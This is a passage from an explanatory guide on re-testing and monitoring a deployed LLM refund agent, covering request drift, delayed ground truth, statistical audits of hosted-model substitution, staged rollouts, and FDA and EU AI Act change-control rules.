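| New model version | Almost everything | All the honest requests, compared with the original reference condition, and new attacks with a fresh budget |
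| New instructions | Decisions and resistance to attack | The same honest requests and a shorter round of attacks |
| New tool | Results that depend on the tool's data or powers | The whole system with the tool working, failing and returning hostile text |
| New user group | The average success rate | New requests from that group, with a margin of its own |
| New attack | The claim about attackers | The attack and variations on it. After a repair, a fresh attack budget and the honest requests |
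| Incident | The claim that failed | The same situation and similar ones, before and after the repair |
| Passage of time | The resemblance between test requests and current ones | A fresh sample of recent requests |

Six months is a guess until the shop measures how quickly its requests change. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) lists monitoring, continuous validation and re-evaluation as separate stages after deployment. For the shop, these could mean watching live requests, repeating known tests, and checking whether the claim and its margin still suit the business.

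### Changed requests and changed answers

The mix of requests is the simplest thing to monitor. One way to compare two mixes is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares.

| Reason for the request | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Changed mind | 40% | 30% |
| Arrived damaged | 30% | 25% |
| Never arrived | 20% | 35% |
| Wrong item | 10% | 10% |

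Here the distance is

½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0) = 0.15.

The distance ranges from zero for identical mixes to one for mixes with no overlap. Even if nothing had changed, chance would produce an average distance of about 0.03 between two samples of 1,000 requests, and about 0.09 between two samples of 100. With 1,000 requests from each month, 0.15 is a real change. It may be harmless if the agent handles missing parcels as well as it handles changes of mind, so the developer should check the success rate for the reason that became more common.

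This kind of monitoring helps high-risk systems detect when they operate outside their intended domain, as AESIA expects. But it can't detect a change in the right answer. Suppose a court rules that the 30 days run from delivery instead of purchase, and nobody updates the agent. If delivery takes four days, the agent will refuse every valid request made 31 to 34 days after purchase. Customers still write the same kinds of messages about the same kinds of orders, so the distance stays near 0.03.

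Data drift is a change in the inputs, and concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. To find concept drift, the shop needs to know what the right decisions were.

### Right answers that arrive late or never

Counting complaints is a poor substitute for checking the agent's decisions against the right answers. Suppose the agent refuses 3,000 requests in October, 300 of them wrongly, and 30% of those 300 customers complain within six weeks. In early November the developer may have heard from only 20 of them, and would estimate an error rate of 0.7% instead of 10%. Even with all 90 complaints, the estimate would be only 3%. If the shop then makes its complaint form harder to find, complaints may halve while the error rate stays the same. Customers who received money they weren't owed rarely complain.

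Comparing October's complaints after six weeks with June's after six weeks corrects for the delay in complaints, but it still misses wrong decisions that nobody complains about. To find those, clerks can decide 100 randomly chosen requests a week without seeing the agent's decisions. After four weeks they would have 400, as many as in the June test. A fall from 88% to 83% would then be about twice the standard error of the comparison, so the shop would have a fair chance of noticing it within a month or two. The clerks also need to know about the court's ruling, or they will repeat the agent's mistake.

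### Detecting that a hosted model has changed

A developer who rents a model can check whether it is still the one she tested. During the original test she sends a fixed set of prompts many times and stores the answers. Later she repeats this and compares the two distributions of answers. Comparing single answers wouldn't work, because even an unchanged model's answers to the same prompt vary.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same character or token. The distance between two sets of answers is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. For example, if these averages were 12, 14 and 9 positions (invented figures), the distance would be 12 + 14 − 2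 × 9 = 8. Two sets from the same model would give a distance near zero.

Gao and colleagues tested models that they had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text). The median detection rate was 77.4% with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the study, and all of Together AI's services passed.

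Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test detected compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and that changing the serving software could make the same model look like a different one.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler follow-up for auditing relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. The auditor sends five prompts 50 times each, and each prompt asks the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which items they pick most often, so the 50 answers to each prompt form a recognisable pattern, which the auditor compares with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models whose costs were reported.

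For those four models, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time. This average covers 15 substitute models and only one honest case, so it is compatible with false alarms in up to 8% of honest cases. Harmless changes, such as adding a neutral instruction or shortening the permitted answer, sometimes set off the alarm too, and some larger changes to the settings did so in every audit. A customer who suspects fraud would consider these false alarms, but the refund developer may welcome them because a hidden instruction can change refund decisions even if the model is the same.

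A supplier might replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tests for this by running a separate copy of the advertised model and counting the supplier's answers that are very improbable under that model. It first adjusts for ordinary differences in settings, which shift all the answers together. With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, while the paper's adaptation of Gao's test detected none in the set-ups where it compared the two. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 services that ran the advertised model. But in one set-up the test almost never detected substitution by the previous release of the same model. It also requires a copy of the model, which customers of closed models don't have.

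Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *KBF* that they detected all 155 substitutions they tried and had no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. With only 16 honest comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 17%.

A developer can monitor one service over time with much cheaper checks. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for very short prompts to which a model has two almost equally probable answers, because a tiny change to the model can make one answer more likely. They use five such prompts with three answers each. Given one changed and one unchanged model, their method ranked the pair correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for Gao's test at the same cost and 50% for guessing. They also checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice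 from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers that the researchers contacted declined to give details.

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 18 false alarms a year. Leshin and colleagues instead accumulate evidence across checks and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Their system detected changes of model, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next hourly check, but needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. Each check uses 800 short requests. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine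 failed.

An alarm shows that answers have changed, but not whether they are worse. In Gao and colleagues' data, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their programming accuracy scores. The refund developer should therefore rerun the honest requests after an alarm. She should also mix the fixed prompts into ordinary traffic, because Miao and colleagues warn that a dishonest relay could recognise audit prompts and send only those to the right model.

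### Releasing a new version in stages

Even a planned update can fail in ways that the tests missed, so the shop can give version 2.4 to a few customers first. At 100,000 requests a year, about 3,800 arrive in two weeks, and version 2.4 would handle about 190 of them if it received 5%. If a fault cut the success rate from 88% to 60%, this limited release would cause about 54 extra wrong decisions in the first two weeks, compared with about 1,070 in a full release.

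The software should randomly assign each customer, not each request, to a version. Otherwise a cheat denied under version 2.3 could keep asking until he reaches version 2.4.

Before the release, the developer sets the conditions for rolling back to the old version. One unauthorised refund could be enough. For ordinary mistakes, clerks could check all 190 decisions by version 2.4 and 400 by version 2.3, and the shop would roll back if the new version scored more than five points lower. It shouldn't wait for statistical significance, because delaying a good update usually does less harm than keeping a bad one. This rule would trigger a rollback about one time in 25 if the two versions were equally good, and about 93% of the time if the new version were ten points worse. It would usually miss a drop of two or three points, so the shop should raise the new version's share of decisions gradually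 and keep checking.

The shop can roll back only if the old version still exists, and the supplier may have retired its model. Rolling back can also reopen a weakness that version 2.4 fixed. In either case, the shop needs staff who can take over the requests.

### Changes planned in advance

The shop knows its supplier will release updates, so it can decide now which to accept and what tests they must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of AI-enabled medical devices to do this through a predetermined change control plan. As Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely effects. The FDA authorises the plan as part of the first marketing application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined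 Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024).

The current version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025 and followed a final version of December 2024. Manufacturers don't need a new application for each change that a change control plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), but the guidance explains which changes still require one.

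A similar plan for the refund agent could cover updates to the same supplier's model. Each update would have to pass a test of 800 honest requests with a five-point margin and withstand 30 new testers. Letting the agent answer in Polish or pay larger refunds would fall outside the plan and need a new decision.

The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems. It requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified beforehand in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but many providers under the AI Act assess their own systems, so it's possible that no one outside the company has checked whether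 the planned tests are strict enough.

Article 72 of the Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. They must include a written monitoring plan in the technical documentation and, where relevant, analyze how the system interacts with other AI systems.

The original article required the Commission to set a template for the plan by February 2026. The Digital Omnibus instead gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, according to the legal summary *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of AI in regulated products should check when their monitoring duty begins, because Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026, two years before the other duties for such products.

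### A full test or a small one

Running 400 honest requests in two conditions takes the refund agent a little over two hours. The 500 attack attempts could take 500 hours of people's time, since each can last up to an hour. A regression set, a small collection of cases that developers run after every change, might contain 40 requests and take seven minutes.

The small set can miss rare faults. If an update breaks 2% of requests, a random set of 40 has a 45% chance of including none of them, while a set of 400 almost certainly includes some. Forty requests are also too few to renew the equivalence claim, because the 90% interval would extend almost nine percentage points on either side of the measured difference.

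Ordinary variation also makes a single failure hard to interpret. If 9% of outcomes flip between runs when nothing has changed, three or four of the 40 will flip. The developer should therefore choose mostly requests that the agent decided correctly in ten earlier runs, so that one failure is a reason to investigate. She can include ambiguous dates, past incidents and cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

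She should also check the output's format. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of Claude versions in which database and login code remained stable but structured output often changed. One version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A refund agent could make the right decision but return it in a format the payment system can't read. The paper also reports that one function passed its tests one day and failed them the next. It suggests a silent infrastructure change as the cause, but a single pass and a single failure could also be ordinary variation.

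Testing only the part that changed is risky with language models. After Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on programming examples, they could detect a difference in how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs. They detected a change in wording, which isn't necessarily a loss of quality, but an update meant for programmers could also affect refund decisions.

The developer can run the small set every night and after every change, and stop a release if a test fails. If the tests pass, the next stage of testing can begin. When the supplier replaces the model or the June results expire, she needs to run the full set of honest requests and new attacks before she can renew the claim.
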